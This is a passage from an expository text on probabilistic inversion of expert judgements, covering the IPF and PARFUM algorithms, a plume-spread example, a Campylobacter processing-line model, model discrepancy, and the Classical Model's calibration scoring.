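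A requirement can fix the total weight of any identifiable group of samples. An analyst who wants to narrow down the elasticity could ask the expert how likely 18 groups would be after the rise in profits if there are 12 today. The answer would fix the total weight of the samples with that pair of values. Kraan shows that inversion can easily use any information analysts have collected about how observables depend on one another.

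Quantiles do not describe the distribution within an interval. Probabilistic inversion multiplies the weights of all samples in the same combination of intervals by the same number, so their relative weights stay as they were in the starting distribution. Kraan proves that the approximation improves with a finer division of the outputs and a larger sample. In the limit, the weighted sample gives the closest exact solution.

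### Two rules for changing the weights

A single adjustment of the weights is enough when there is only one observable, but when there are several, correcting the weights for one usually makes them wrong for another. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) therefore corrects for each observable in turn and repeats the cycle until the changes become negligible. According to Neslo and Cooke, J. Kruithof first described the procedure in 1937, in a Dutch paper on telephone traffic, and others later rediscovered it.

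For two observables, the samples can be arranged in a table. The row shows which interval the first observable falls into, and the column shows the interval for the second. Let pᵢⱼ be the total weight of the samples in row i and column j, let rᵢ be the current total of row i, and let cⱼ be the current total of column j. The experts' answers require row totals aᵢ and column totals bⱼ. IPF alternates between two updates:

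correct the rows: new pᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ × aᵢ / rᵢ

correct the columns: new pᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ × bⱼ / cⱼ

Each update makes the smallest change, measured by relative information, that corrects either the row totals or the column totals. Mathematicians call this an I-projection.

Neslo and Cooke work through an example with ten samples. The parameters are the values that people place on four options, a₁ to a₄. Researchers can't observe these values, but they can observe which options people choose. When offered a₁, a₂ and a₃, 50% of people choose a₁, 30% choose a₂ and 20% choose a₃. When offered a₂, a₃ and a₄, 25% choose a₂, 50% choose a₃ and 25% choose a₄. Each sample is an imaginary person with a randomly drawn value for each of the four options, who picks the offered option with the highest value.

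From the first set of options, two of the ten imaginary people choose a₁, three choose a₂ and five choose a₃. The first update multiplies the weights of the two who choose a₁ by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the weights of the five who choose a₃ by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The weights of the three who choose a₂ don't change. The shares for the first set are now correct, but the shares for the second set are 45%, 41% and 14% instead of 25%, 50% and 25%. Correcting these lowers the share of a₁ in the first set from 50% to 44%. The errors shrink with each round, and after 17 rounds there are none in Neslo and Cooke's figures.

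Imre Csiszár published the main theorem about IPF in 1975. For a table like this one, it guarantees that IPF converges if at least one solution has zeros wherever the starting table has them, and that the limit is the solution closest to the starting distribution. Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, states the result more generally, for any finite number of closed linear constraints on a finite list of possibilities. This covers the re-weighting algorithm, because requirements on quantiles are linear in the weights and a computer's sample is always finite. Eckstein and Lakhal (2025), in *Exponential convergence of general iterative proportional fitting procedures*, proved that convergence is exponentially fast for a broad class of linear constraints, including many on continuous quantities.

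These guarantees apply only if a solution exists. If none does, IPF may never settle, and the result depends on when the analyst stops it. PARFUM (Parameter Fitting for Uncertain Models), which Cooke introduced in 1994, avoids this by averaging. Its iterative version calculates the row correction and the column correction separately from the same weights, then takes the midpoint:

new pᵢⱼ = ½ × pᵢⱼ × (aᵢ / rᵢ + bⱼ / cⱼ)

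PARFUM averages the corrections for all the observables, even if there are more than two. One of Neslo and Cooke's imaginary people chooses a₁ from the first set and a₃ from the second. The correction for the first set raises this person's weight from 0.1 to 0.25. The correction for the second set leaves it at 0.1, because five of the ten people already choose a₃ from that set, as required. PARFUM therefore changes the weight to 0.175, while IPF raises it to 0.305 by the end of its first round.

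PARFUM takes 75 rounds to reach a solution in this example, and its solution differs slightly from IPF's. The same person's weight ends at 0.3547, compared with 0.3550 under IPF. Two different sets of weights can both reproduce the required shares because six different pairs of choices occur among the ten people, and the requirements leave one degree of freedom in the weights. IPF finds the solution closest to the starting distribution, which PARFUM does not guarantee.

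Du and colleagues measure the misfit in iterative PARFUM by adding up the relative information of each separately corrected table with respect to the current one, and prove that this sum never increases. They also prove that the relative information between successive rounds shrinks to zero, and that if the problem has a solution, any table the algorithm converges to is a solution. They do not prove that the algorithm always converges, since ever-smaller steps can in principle continue to drift. Neslo and Cooke report that František Matúš supplied a proof of convergence in 2007, which was still unpublished when they wrote.

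Du and colleagues generally recommend IPF when a solution exists. They prefer PARFUM when none does, because it spreads the misfit more evenly over the observables.

### A plume example

The plume model from the nuclear study shows what happens with realistic numbers. It describes the sideways spread σ of a plume, in metres, at a distance of x metres downwind from the release:

σ(x) = A·xᴮ

This has the same form as a model with a constant elasticity. B is the elasticity of the spread with respect to distance, so doubling the distance always multiplies the spread by 2ᴮ. The panel estimated the spread at five distances, and Du and colleagues use two of them to keep the example simple. These are the panel's combined answers:

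| Distance downwind | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 33 m | 94.9 m | 195 m |
| 1 km | 64.8 m | 172 m | 346 m |

The published accounts differ on how the analysts combined the panel's answers. Kraan writes that the experts were weighted equally, whereas Du and colleagues write that they were weighted by performance. The quantiles are the same in both works, and the inversion uses them as fixed inputs.

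For the starting distribution, Du and colleagues let A take any value between 0 and 1.5 with equal probability, and B any value between 0.5 and 1.3, independently of A. They draw 10,000 pairs and calculate the spread at both distances for each. The table shows the percentage of the total weight in each combination of intervals, before and after 200 rounds of IPF:

| Spread at 500 m | Up to 64.8 m at 1 km | 64.8–172 m at 1 km | 172–346 m at 1 km | Over 346 m at 1 km | Row total |
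|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 m | 19.66 → 4.61 | 0.06 → 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 19.72 → 5 |
| 33–94.9 m | 4.07 → 0.39 | 16.42 → 42.53 | 0.50 → 2.08 | 0 | 20.99 → 45 |
| 94.9–195 m | 0 | 0.94 → 2.08 | 11.96 → 42.70 | 1.55 → 0.22 | 14.45 → 45 |
| Over 195 m | 0 | 0 | 0.08 → 0.22 | 44.76 → 4.78 | 44.84 → 5 |
| Column total | 23.73 → 5 | 17.42 → 45 | 12.54 → 45 | 46.31 → 5 | 100 |

The starting distribution describes plumes poorly. Nearly 45% of its samples have a spread above 195 m at 500 m, but the panel gives that range a probability of only 5%. IPF reduces the weight of each of the 4,476 samples in the bottom right cell to about a tenth, and multiplies the weights in the two large middle cells by 2.6 and 3.6.

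The zeros have two causes. The three cells at the bottom left would require a plume to narrow as it travels, which is physically impossible and cannot happen in the model for any positive B. The three at the top right would require the spread to grow by a factor of more than 3.6 between 500 m and 1 km. That is impossible here only because the analysts capped B at 1.3, which limits the factor to about 2.5. IPF multiplies weights, so a cell that starts at zero stays at zero in both cases.

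PARFUM gives almost the same table as IPF. The top left cell is 4.39% instead of 4.61%, and its neighbours are 0.61% instead of 0.39%. The relative information with respect to the starting table is 0.8219 for PARFUM and 0.8166 for IPF, so IPF stays slightly closer to it, as Csiszár's theorem requires.

The biggest change is in how the parameters vary together. A and B were independent in the starting sample, but Du and colleagues find a strong negative correlation after re-weighting, because the plume is far too wide when both are large and far too narrow when both are small. To produce the median spread of 94.9 m at 500 m, A has to be about 0.66 if B is 0.8, but only about 0.19 if B is 1. Swapping the values of A gives spreads of about 27 m and 330 m, both outside the panel's 90% interval. If someone drew A and B independently from separately published intervals, the draws would include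 many such combinations, and the predictions would no longer match the experts' answers.

In the final table, the plume's spreads at 500 m and 1 km are in matching intervals about 95% of the time. This close link comes from the model and the starting distribution. No expert mentioned A, B or a correlation between them, and the quantiles contained no information about whether a plume that is unusually wide at 500 m will also be unusually wide at 1 km.

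### PREJUDICE and the choice of samples

Re-weighting can only use parameter combinations that are already in the sample. If the starting distribution rarely produces the outputs that the experts consider likely, a few samples have to receive most of the weight, or there may be no solution. PREJUDICE (Processing Expert Judgement into Code Parameters), which Kraan describes in detail, finds better samples by working backwards from outputs to parameters. It takes combinations of the experts' quantiles, such as a 5% spread at 500 m with a median spread at 1 km, and uses numerical optimisation to find the parameter values that come closest to producing each combination. It then draws samples around those values and finds the weights with the least relative information. The iterative version also uses the mathematics of the optimisation to identify where further samples would help most.

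Kraan compared PREJUDICE with the original one-step version of PARFUM on the plume model, using all five distances and 900 samples for each method. PREJUDICE reproduced the panel's quantiles to within 4%, and PARFUM to within 20%. The parameters differed much more. The rank correlation between A and B was −0.90 with PREJUDICE and −0.06 with PARFUM, whose samples covered a narrower range of values. Comparing only the predicted quantiles would have shown a moderate difference in accuracy, but not the large difference in how the parameters are related.

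Du and colleagues considered PREJUDICE the most sophisticated method available at the time, but thought it unsuitable for general-purpose software. Working backwards can require a lot of computation, and may be too difficult for some models.

### How inversion differs from Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating also begins with a distribution over parameters, called the prior, and changes it in the light of new information. The information usually consists of measurements, and it enters through a likelihood, which is the probability of obtaining those measurements if the parameters had particular values. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A common assumption is that each measurement equals the model's prediction plus a random error:

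d = T(x) + ε

The difference from probabilistic inversion is easiest to see in a model whose only parameter is also its prediction. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. A measurement of 100, from an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, gives a posterior with a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 8.9. After a second, independent measurement of 100, the mean is 97.8 and the standard deviation is 6.7. More measurements would narrow the distribution further.

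Now suppose there are no measurements, but an expert's distribution for the quantity is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Probabilistic inversion must reproduce this distribution, so the parameter also gets a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The starting mean of 80 has no effect, because each output comes from only one parameter value, so the expert's distribution fully determines the parameter's. If a second expert gives the same distribution and the analyst averages the two, the result stays the same.

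It makes sense to treat measurements and expert distributions differently. A measurement is evidence about the quantity, and independent measurement errors tend to cancel out. An expert's distribution is already a conclusion drawn from evidence, and two experts may well have relied on the same evidence. An analyst could still treat an expert's answer as data and write down a likelihood for it, but would have to specify how reliable the expert is and how closely different experts' errors are related. Such a likelihood could correct for known overconfidence. Inversion makes no such correction, so the analyst has to make any adjustment for poor calibration beforehand.

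There is also a form of Bayesian inference that works almost exactly like inversion. Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2017), in *A Consistent Bayesian Formulation for Stochastic Inverse Problems Based on Push-forward Measures*, begin with a prior over the parameters and a probability density for the model's outputs. They look for a posterior that is "consistent", meaning that its push-forward matches the given density exactly. Their solution is

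posterior density at x = prior density at x × (observed density at T(x)) / (push-forward density of the prior at T(x)).

This is the same as the formula for the solution with the least relative information, with the prior as the starting distribution. The method needs no iterative fitting. The analyst runs the model on a sample from the prior, estimates the density of the outputs, and uses that estimate in the formula. However, the method requires the complete observed density, including how the outputs vary together, whereas IPF and PARFUM can work with a few quantiles for each output.

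Butler and colleagues also require that the observed density never exceed some fixed multiple of the density that the model predicts from the prior, so the prior and model must allow for every outcome that is possible under the observed density. They acknowledge that this condition may fail if the model is seriously biased.

One of their theorems bears directly on calibration. It uses the total variation distance, which they define as the absolute difference between two densities, added up over all possible values. If two observed densities differ by a certain amount on this measure and the prior stays the same, the two posteriors differ by exactly the same amount. Given a complete distribution for the outputs, inversion therefore neither magnifies nor reduces an error in the experts' answers.

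Analysts can combine inversion with Bayesian updating. Kraan compares the starting distribution to a Bayesian prior in its role, and Kraan and Bedford note that the result of an inversion can also serve as a prior. Statisticians do something similar in prior-predictive elicitation, where they derive priors from judgements about future data. For the plume, analysts could use the experts' answers to obtain a joint distribution for A and B. If someone then released a tracer gas and measured how far it spread, the analysts could update that distribution through a likelihood for the measurements. With enough measurements, the posterior could move well away from what the experts had said.

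## Where calibration can be lost in the inversion

An exact inversion preserves the probability the experts gave each interval. The plume panel gave a 5% chance that the spread at 500 m would be below 33 m, so in an exact solution the samples that predict a spread below 33 m have a total weight of 5%. A calibration check counts how many measured values fall into each interval, so for the quantities the panel assessed, it must give the same result for the fitted model as for the panel. The inversion can change the shape of the distribution inside an interval, but that does not affect the count.

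This guarantee covers only the quantities in the questions, and no one needs a model to predict those because the experts already have. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, point out that inversion is useful only if people will apply the model to a different situation. In their example, a manager uses information about one project's total cost to infer the costs of its activities, then uses those to predict the total cost of another project. The new prediction may be poorly calibrated even if the old one was perfectly calibrated. Its calibration depends on how the errors in different answers are related and on whether the model's equations hold in the new situation, and a few quantiles contain little information about either.

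### Predicting beyond the experts' answers

A small invented model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose yearly losses from some kind of AI-enabled crime depend on a capability level x:

log₁₀(yearly loss) = a + b·x

The level x is 0 for today's AI systems and 1 for a more capable generation. The parameter a is the logarithm of today's loss, and b is the amount each further level adds to that logarithm. An expert assesses the losses at x = 0 and x = 1. Each answer is a normal distribution for the logarithm of the loss, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each 90% interval extends a factor of about 6.6 either side of the median. The analyst wants to know the loss at x = 3.

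Write y₀, y₁ and y₃ for the logarithms of the losses at the three levels. Since a is y₀ and b is y₁ − y₀, the model predicts

y₃ = y₀ + 3(y₁ − y₀) = 3y₁ − 2y₀.

If y₀ and y₁ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the variance of y₃ is

9 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 − 12 × 0.25ρ = 3.25 − 3ρ.

The 90% interval at x = 3 extends above and below the median by a factor of about 925 if the correlation is zero, and about 17 if it is 0.9. For a median of $1 billion, the interval runs from about $1 million to $925 billion with zero correlation, and from about $60 million to $17 billion with a correlation of 0.9. Both distributions reproduce the expert's two answers exactly, so checking x = 0 and x = 1 separately could not distinguish them.

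A low correlation isn't always the cautious choice. Halfway between the two questions, at x = 0.5, a correlation of zero gives a narrower interval (a factor of 3.8) than a correlation of 0.9 does (a factor of 6.3). Independent errors partly cancel when the model averages the two answers, but they add up when it extends the line beyond them.

If the expert says nothing about the correlation, it comes from the starting distribution. Suppose the analyst starts with independent normal distributions for a and b, and s is the standard deviation for b. The solution closest to this starting distribution then satisfies

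ρ / (1 − ρ²) = 0.25 / s².

If s is 1, the correlation is 0.24 and the interval at x = 3 extends by a factor of about 420. If s is 0.25, the correlation is 0.88 and the factor is about 19. An analyst might choose either value without much thought, since the inversion will replace the starting distribution. Du and colleagues note that there was no guidance on choosing the starting distributions for their plume example. They also warn that some inversions have trivial solutions in which the predicted quantities always rise and fall together, and that analysts may have physical grounds for rejecting these. In the loss model, such a solution would fix b at a single value, so the interval at x = 3 would be no wider than at x = 0.

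Small errors in the answers can also become large errors in the predictions. Suppose the expert's median is half the true loss at x = 0 and twice the true loss at x = 1. On the logarithmic scale, the first median is 0.3 too low and the second is 0.3 too high. Both true values are well inside the expert's intervals, so both would count as hits in a calibration check. But at x = 3 the predicted median is too high by 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is a factor of 32. The true value is then outside the 90% interval for a correlation of 0.9, which extends 1.22 from the median, but inside the interval for a correlation of zero.

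The fit loses calibration because the two errors differ. If both medians were half the true loss, the prediction at x = 3 would also be half the true loss. Because the errors are in opposite directions, the median for b is too high by 0.6, but a correlation of 0.9 implies a 90% interval for b of only ±0.37. The true value is outside that interval, so the fitted distribution is overconfident about the slope, which neither answer tested on its own.

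The plume panel's answers provide a more realistic example, because the panel also assessed the spread at 3, 10 and 30 km. Suppose the analysts had asked only about 500 m and 1 km. A curve through those two medians gives a spread of about 3,180 m at 30 km, close to the panel's own median of 2,820 m. But if the logarithms of the spread at 500 m and 1 km were roughly normal and independent, the 90% interval at 30 km would extend by a factor of about 730 in each direction. The panel's interval, from 1,100 m to 8,250 m, extends by a factor of less than three. To get an interval that narrow from the two short distances, the analysts would have needed a correlation of about 0.98, which they did not have to guess because they also asked about the longer distances.

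### Asking experts how quantities vary together

One remedy is to ask the experts about the correlation, or about something from which the analyst can calculate it. Werner and colleagues call two quantities dependent for a person if learning about one would change what that person believes about the other. In the loss model, someone who learned that today's losses were higher than expected might conclude that victims report fewer crimes than assumed in the statistics, and would then raise the estimate for x = 1 as well. Another person might think the main uncertainty is how criminals would use better AI, and learn little about that from today's losses. The two could give the same quantiles, but the analyst would need a different correlation for each.

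Few people have a feeling for correlation coefficients, so analysts often ask for a conditional exceedance probability. A suitable question would be: "Suppose the loss at x = 0 turned out to be above your median. How likely is it that the loss at x = 1 would also be above your median?" An answer of 50% means that the first loss gives no information about whether the second will be high, and an answer of 100% means that they are always high together. For two jointly normal quantities, the probability is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians, so the analyst can solve for the correlation:

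| Answer | Correlation | Factor by which the 90% interval at x = 3 extends each way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 925 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 150 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 31 |
| 86% | 0.9 | 17 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 11 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.6 |

An expert who hesitates between 80% and 90% is choosing between a factor of 31 and a factor of 11, probably without knowing it. The analyst should show the expert what each answer implies at x = 3 and ask whether that seems reasonable.

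The table also assumes that the quantities are jointly normal. A copula is a distribution that describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies by itself. As Werner and colleagues explain, two copulas can have the same rank correlation but behave very differently at the extremes. This matters in risk analysis because the worst outcomes often occur when several things go wrong together. The analyst cannot tell such copulas apart from an answer about medians, but could ask the same question about higher quantiles, such as how likely one loss is to exceed its 95% quantile if the other does, and compare the answers with what different copulas imply.

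Extreme cases are hard to judge, so some analysts break the question down. In a method that Werner and colleagues describe, and that Arbenz and Canestraro used with actuaries, experts list the events that could make one quantity extremely large. For each event, they estimate the probability that it is present when the first quantity is extremely large, and the probability that it would make a second quantity extremely large too. The analyst multiplies the two probabilities for each event and adds up the products. The actuaries found this easy to do, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that their answers were accurate.

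The analyst can sometimes avoid asking about dependence by asking about a combination of the quantities. The ratio of the loss at x = 1 to the loss at x = 0 is as observable as the losses, and its logarithm is b. If the expert's 90% interval for the ratio extends by a factor of 2.3 in each direction, the correlation must be about 0.9. I expect many experts would find this question more natural than one about conditional probabilities.

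A few quantiles for a combination of variables only partly determine the dependence between them, and the rest comes from the starting distribution. Du and colleagues tested this with 10,000 pairs of numbers that had a correlation of 0.5. They reweighted the pairs so that each number, and the sum of the two, had the quantiles it would have if the numbers were independent. If these quantiles had fully determined the dependence, the correlation would have fallen to about zero. It fell to 0.20 with three quantiles for each and to 0.14 with seven. Adding requirements on two further combinations lowered it only to 0.13.

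Experts' answers to detailed questions about dependence can contradict one another. An expert who gives a 10% chance that a loss exceeds some amount cannot, without contradiction, give a 15% chance that this loss and another both exceed it. Werner (2018), in *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, developed a method that divides the joint distribution into smaller and smaller regions and works out which answers are still possible at each step. He also had experts describe the scenarios behind their beliefs before giving any numbers. He applied these methods to risks in British universities, terrorism insurance and antibiotic resistance.

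Consistent answers about dependence can still be poorly calibrated, and their calibration is harder to check than that of a single interval. Whether two losses both turn out to be above their medians is one yes-or-no outcome. An analyst would need many pairs to tell an expert whose 80% answers come true 80% of the time from one whose 80% answers come true only 60% of the time.

### When the answers contradict the model

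A third question about losses would tell us more about the correlation, but the answer could also conflict with the model. At x = 2, the loss model predicts a variance of 1.25 − ρ. If the expert's standard deviation there is 0.7, the correlation must be 0.76. If it is 0.4, the correlation would have to be 1.09, which is impossible, so no jointly normal distribution for a and b can reproduce all three answers. The expert may have made a mistake, or may believe something that a straight line cannot represent, for example that losses will level off near some maximum.

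Conflicts like this are common. Du and colleagues conclude that "in practice probabilistic inversions are typically infeasible". One of their examples, a model of chicken slaughter in the Netherlands, tracks Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, as carcasses go through scalding, defeathering, evisceration, washing and chilling. At each stage, bacteria move between the carcass and its surroundings, die or wash off, and some leak out of the gut. As in the soil model, the parameters are mostly transfer coefficients, which nobody can measure directly.

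Van der Fels-Klerx, Cooke and colleagues (2005), in *A structured expert judgment study for a model of campylobacter transmission*, therefore asked experts about numbers of bacteria on particular birds. Jóźwiak (2008), in *Updating parameters of the chicken processing line model*, describes the questions the twelve experts answered. One question asked them to imagine an infected flock with 100,000 bacteria on each carcass and 100 million in each gram of gut contents, and to estimate the number of bacteria on the first and last carcasses after each processing stage. They answered similar questions about a flock with 10,000 bacteria on each carcass and none inside, and about the hundredth bird of a clean flock that followed an infected one. They also estimated how much faeces would leak from a carcass.

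This gave six quantities for each of the first three stages. For each stage, Du and colleagues drew 50,000 samples from a broad starting distribution and ran 50 rounds of IPF and PARFUM. Neither algorithm reproduced the experts' quantiles, and further rounds did not help significantly. After trying more samples, the researchers concluded that the experts' answers did not really fit the model.

The cause was a conflict between one expert's answers and the equations, not disagreement among the experts. The analysts had weighted the experts by their performance on test questions, and the best-performing combination gave all the weight to that expert.

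The equations show one way it could arise. In the original model, the same share of bacteria stayed on the skin in both flocks, but the infected birds began with ten times as many and could pick up more from leaking faeces. The first infected bird therefore had to leave each stage with at least ten times as many bacteria on its skin as the first bird of the other flock. No choice of coefficients could match the judgements of an expert who expected a smaller ratio. When Jóźwiak repeated the inversion for scalding at low temperature, IPF put 95% of the probability for the less contaminated bird below the expert's median, as would happen if the expert expected a ratio below ten.

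The results for defeathering were worse. For the last bird of the less contaminated flock, the expert had given a 5% chance that the number would be below a certain value. That probability was 70% in the model fitted with IPF and 30% in the model fitted with PARFUM. If the expert was calibrated about this bird, neither model could be. So when a problem is infeasible, the fitted model is not guaranteed to match the expert's judgements even about the quantities in the questions.

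IPF can also make the fit look better than it is. It corrects for one quantity at a time, so the last quantity in the cycle always has exactly the right quantiles when the algorithm stops. Here the last quantity was the leaking faeces, which matched perfectly while other quantities were far off. An analyst has to compare the quantiles of every quantity, preferably before using the parameters.

The modellers went back to the experts' written reasons, which indicated that it matters whether a bird picked up bacteria during transport or on the farm, because bacteria in the pores of the skin are harder to remove than those on the feathers. So the modellers replaced one transfer coefficient with two, one for each flock. Both algorithms then reproduced the answers for low-temperature scalding and evisceration. Defeathering, washing and air chilling remained infeasible, and the modellers used the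 PARFUM results for those stages. Some of the remaining errors were very large. For the hundredth bird of the clean flock after washing, the fitted distribution lay entirely above the expert's 95% quantile.

### Comparing the fitted model with measurements

A few years later, *Updating Parameters of the Chicken Processing Line Model* (Kurowicka, Nauta and colleagues, 2010) compared the model with carcass measurements that Berrang and Dickens had made in an American slaughterhouse. The data gave the average contamination of five flocks at each stage, on a base-10 logarithmic scale. One flock entered scalding with an average of 7.5, or about 32 million bacteria per carcass. The model predicted an average of about 6 after scalding, which would leave about 3% of the bacteria, but the measured average was 4.5, which left about 0.1%.

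For the four later stages, the measurements for this flock were inside the model's 90% intervals. But those intervals describe individual birds, and the measurements are flock averages, which vary less. Jóźwiak's intervals for the average bird are much narrower, and before any updating they contain only four of the 25 measurements from the five flocks. They may be too narrow for a fair test, because they do not widen from stage to stage, as expected if uncertainty accumulated along the line. The 25 measurements are also related, since each flock contributes five. Even so, the intervals would have to be much wider to contain 90% of the values.

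Kurowicka and colleagues then treated the inverted distribution as a Bayesian prior and updated it with the measurements. This raised the estimated average share of bacteria that moved from the carcass to its surroundings from 76% to 93% for scalding and from 34% to 81% for washing. The updated model also predicted the rise in contamination during defeathering seen in the data.

The authors stress that they used the American data only to illustrate the method, because contamination and processing may differ between the countries. The data did not include the bacteria inside the birds, so they assumed Dutch values for these, and they also had to assume how much birds within a flock varied. The discrepancy therefore does not show that the expert misjudged Dutch slaughterhouses by this much.

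Another possible explanation is the same problem as in the loss model. The experts had considered carcasses with 10,000 or 100,000 bacteria on the skin, but those in the American flock had about 300 times the larger number. The model assumes that scalding removes the same share of bacteria however many there are, and neither the experts' answers nor the inversion tested this assumption at such high numbers. Although the expert behind the parameters had a good calibration score and the inversion for low-temperature scalding was almost exact after the revision, the prediction for scalding was the worst of the five for that flock.

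Correia Carreira, Projahn and colleagues (2022) later used the parameters even further from the original questions, in *Modeling of interventions for reducing external Enterobacteriaceae contamination of broiler carcasses*. They obtained 501 sets of the inverted parameters for each stage and used them as a prior for a different group of bacteria in a German slaughterhouse. They updated the parameters with measurements from that slaughterhouse before relying on them. This is a sensible way to reuse an inversion, although re-weighting the 501 sets cannot help if none of them describes the new situation well.

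### Errors that the parameters absorb

Even a feasible inversion can hide errors in the model. In *Expert judgment*, a set of conference slides, Simon French criticises the practice of asking experts about observable quantities and then fitting a model to their answers, because it relies on the fitted parameters "taking up" all the variation, including any caused by errors in the model. He thinks analysts treat the choice of model too casually. A model contains a great deal of expert knowledge, and choosing one is itself an expert judgement, but few analyses count that choice as a source of uncertainty.

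The loss model shows why this matters. Suppose the expert's answers at x = 0 and x = 1 are perfect, but the true logarithm of the loss follows a slight curve:

a + b·x + 0.25·x(x − 1)

The extra term is zero at both levels in the questions, so the straight line fits there exactly. Between them, the line is off by at most about 15%. At x = 3, the extra term is 1.5, so the true loss is 32 times the prediction. This error is as large as the one from the two inaccurate medians, although here the expert made no mistake.

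Kraan's view is more favourable, much like that of Jones and colleagues: the uncertainty about inverted parameters includes uncertainty about the model. French, in *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, likewise describes the nuclear study as a case in which the analysts really obtained a combination of expert judgement and models. But the experts' doubts about the model can affect the parameters only if they affect the experts' answers. An expert who suspects that losses will curve upwards at high capability may be no less certain about losses at x = 0 and x = 1. That doubt would show up in the answer to a question about x = 3, which the analyst did not ask.

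Absorbed errors are especially a problem when a model is used to predict the effects of an intervention. Kurowicka and colleagues note that a model built from transfer coefficients is better suited to predicting the effects of hygiene measures than one that only describes overall changes in contamination. This advantage depends on each coefficient representing the route it is named after. If the model leaves out a route, the inversion may compensate by raising the coefficient for another. The predicted totals could still be right, but a measure that blocked the second route would appear more effective than it is.

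French proposes calibrating the expert, model and analyst together. He begins with a simpler case, in which an expert estimates several conditional probabilities that combine to give the probability of an event. If the expert chose how to break the probability down, the final probability can be scored as the expert's own. If the analyst chose, a poor result could be due to either of them, so the score applies to both together. A physical model adds a third possible source of error. To test all three together, an analyst would invert the expert's answers for past cases, predict the quantity that matters for the decision, and count how often the measured value fell in the predicted interval.

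The comparison with the American slaughterhouse comes close to such a test and shows what a score for the expert alone can miss. It also shows why testing is difficult, since each combination of expert, model and analyst needs its own series of cases with known results, and a good record in one situation may not carry over to another. French presented the idea as a possibility and ended his talk without a conclusion, saying only that he was uncomfortable ignoring the uncertainty that models introduce.

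### Error terms, coupled models and failed fits

French also suggests writing the error into the model:

y = f(x, θ) + ε

Here f is the model, θ is its parameters, and ε is the difference between the model's prediction and the real value, which statisticians call model discrepancy. The *Discussion* of model discrepancy in the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package describes expert judgement as one way of assessing it, but warns that the assessment is rarely straightforward.

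Adding an error term can make predictions less cautious. In the loss model with a correlation of 0.9 between the two answers, suppose the analyst attributes part of the uncertainty in each answer to an error with a standard deviation of 0.15, independent at each capability level. The 90% interval at x = 3 then shrinks from a factor of 17 to a factor of about 7, because the analyst now treats much of the possible difference between the two answers as error, which leaves less uncertainty about the slope. To get a wider interval, the analyst would have to assume that the error grows with distance from x = 0 and x = 1, where the questions were asked. That is usually realistic, but the analyst can't tell from the two answers how fast the error grows. An explicit error term is still better than none, because other people can see the assumption and argue about it.

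Another approach is to check experts' answers about different parts of a system against one another. Bedford, Wilson and Daneshkhah (2014), in *Assessing parameter uncertainty on coupled models using minimum information methods*, look for ways to keep these answers consistent across several outputs of one model, or outputs along a chain of models. One of their examples is equipment in series, where the system fails if any component fails. An expert who expects a pump to fail ten times a year cannot expect a system that depends on it to fail only six times. Their other example is the spread of a plume and the deposition of its material on the ground. Deposition depends on how much material is in the air above, so answers about deposition limit which answers about the plume are plausible.

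In a chain of models, the inversion for each link can succeed separately and the results can still be incompatible. Checking the links against each other can reveal this, as it did for the mismatch between attempts and successes in the ransomware baseline. Such checks take little effort because they need no measurements, but they cannot detect errors that all the answers share, such as an error that the experts for both links learned from the same textbook.

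An infeasible inversion can expose a problem with the model. *Probabilistic inversion for chicken processing lines* (Cooke, Nauta and colleagues, 2006) argues that experts' judgements about predicted quantities can be used to validate or criticise a model, and the chicken case supports this. If the modellers had asked directly for transfer coefficients, they could have put any set of numbers between 0 and 1 into the equations, and they might not have noticed the problem with the single coefficient.

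The check works only if the model could have failed it. The straight line has two parameters and passes through any two medians, so a good fit to the answers at x = 0 and x = 1 is no evidence that losses follow a line. A third level would provide some evidence, and a level close to the one the analyst cares about would provide the most. Even a good fit to many quantities can be weak evidence if the model places few constraints on them. In *Attribution of Foodborne Pathogens Using Structured Expert Elicitation*, Havelaar, Vargas Galindo and colleagues asked 16 experts what share of illness from each pathogen came from food, the environment, animals, other people and travel. The inversion fitted well for most pathogens, but the shares had to do little more than add up to 100%, which experts can easily ensure. The chicken model was harder to fit because it required experts to agree with a particular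 account of how bacteria move.

A fit can fail because the starting distribution covered too narrow a range, the expert made a mistake, or the equations are wrong, and the failure alone does not show which. Drawing more samples from a wider range can rule out the first explanation, and showing the expert the conflicting answers may show whether the second is right. If modellers then change the equations, they should have a reason besides the better fit, as the modellers in the chicken case did. Even so, those modellers had used the experts' answers to design the second version, so the answers could no longer serve as an independent test of it.

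## How experts' calibration is measured, and whether it carries over

Probability inversion passes the experts' calibration, good or bad, on to the parameters, so the analyst needs a separate way to measure it. The best-known method is the Classical Model, a procedure for scoring experts and combining their answers that Roger Cooke and others developed at Delft in the 1980s. Each expert answers the study's questions and also a set of seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the expert does not know. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing. Cooke and Goossens explain in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* that the analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the true answers to the seed questions support it.

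### Scoring ten answers

Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for N seed questions. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four intervals and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares, p, are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst then calculates 2N times the relative information, the measure that inversion minimises:

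2N × I(s | p) = 2N × Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability, under that distribution, that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke originally called it the calibration score but now prefers "statistical accuracy", to avoid confusion with the engineering sense of "calibration".

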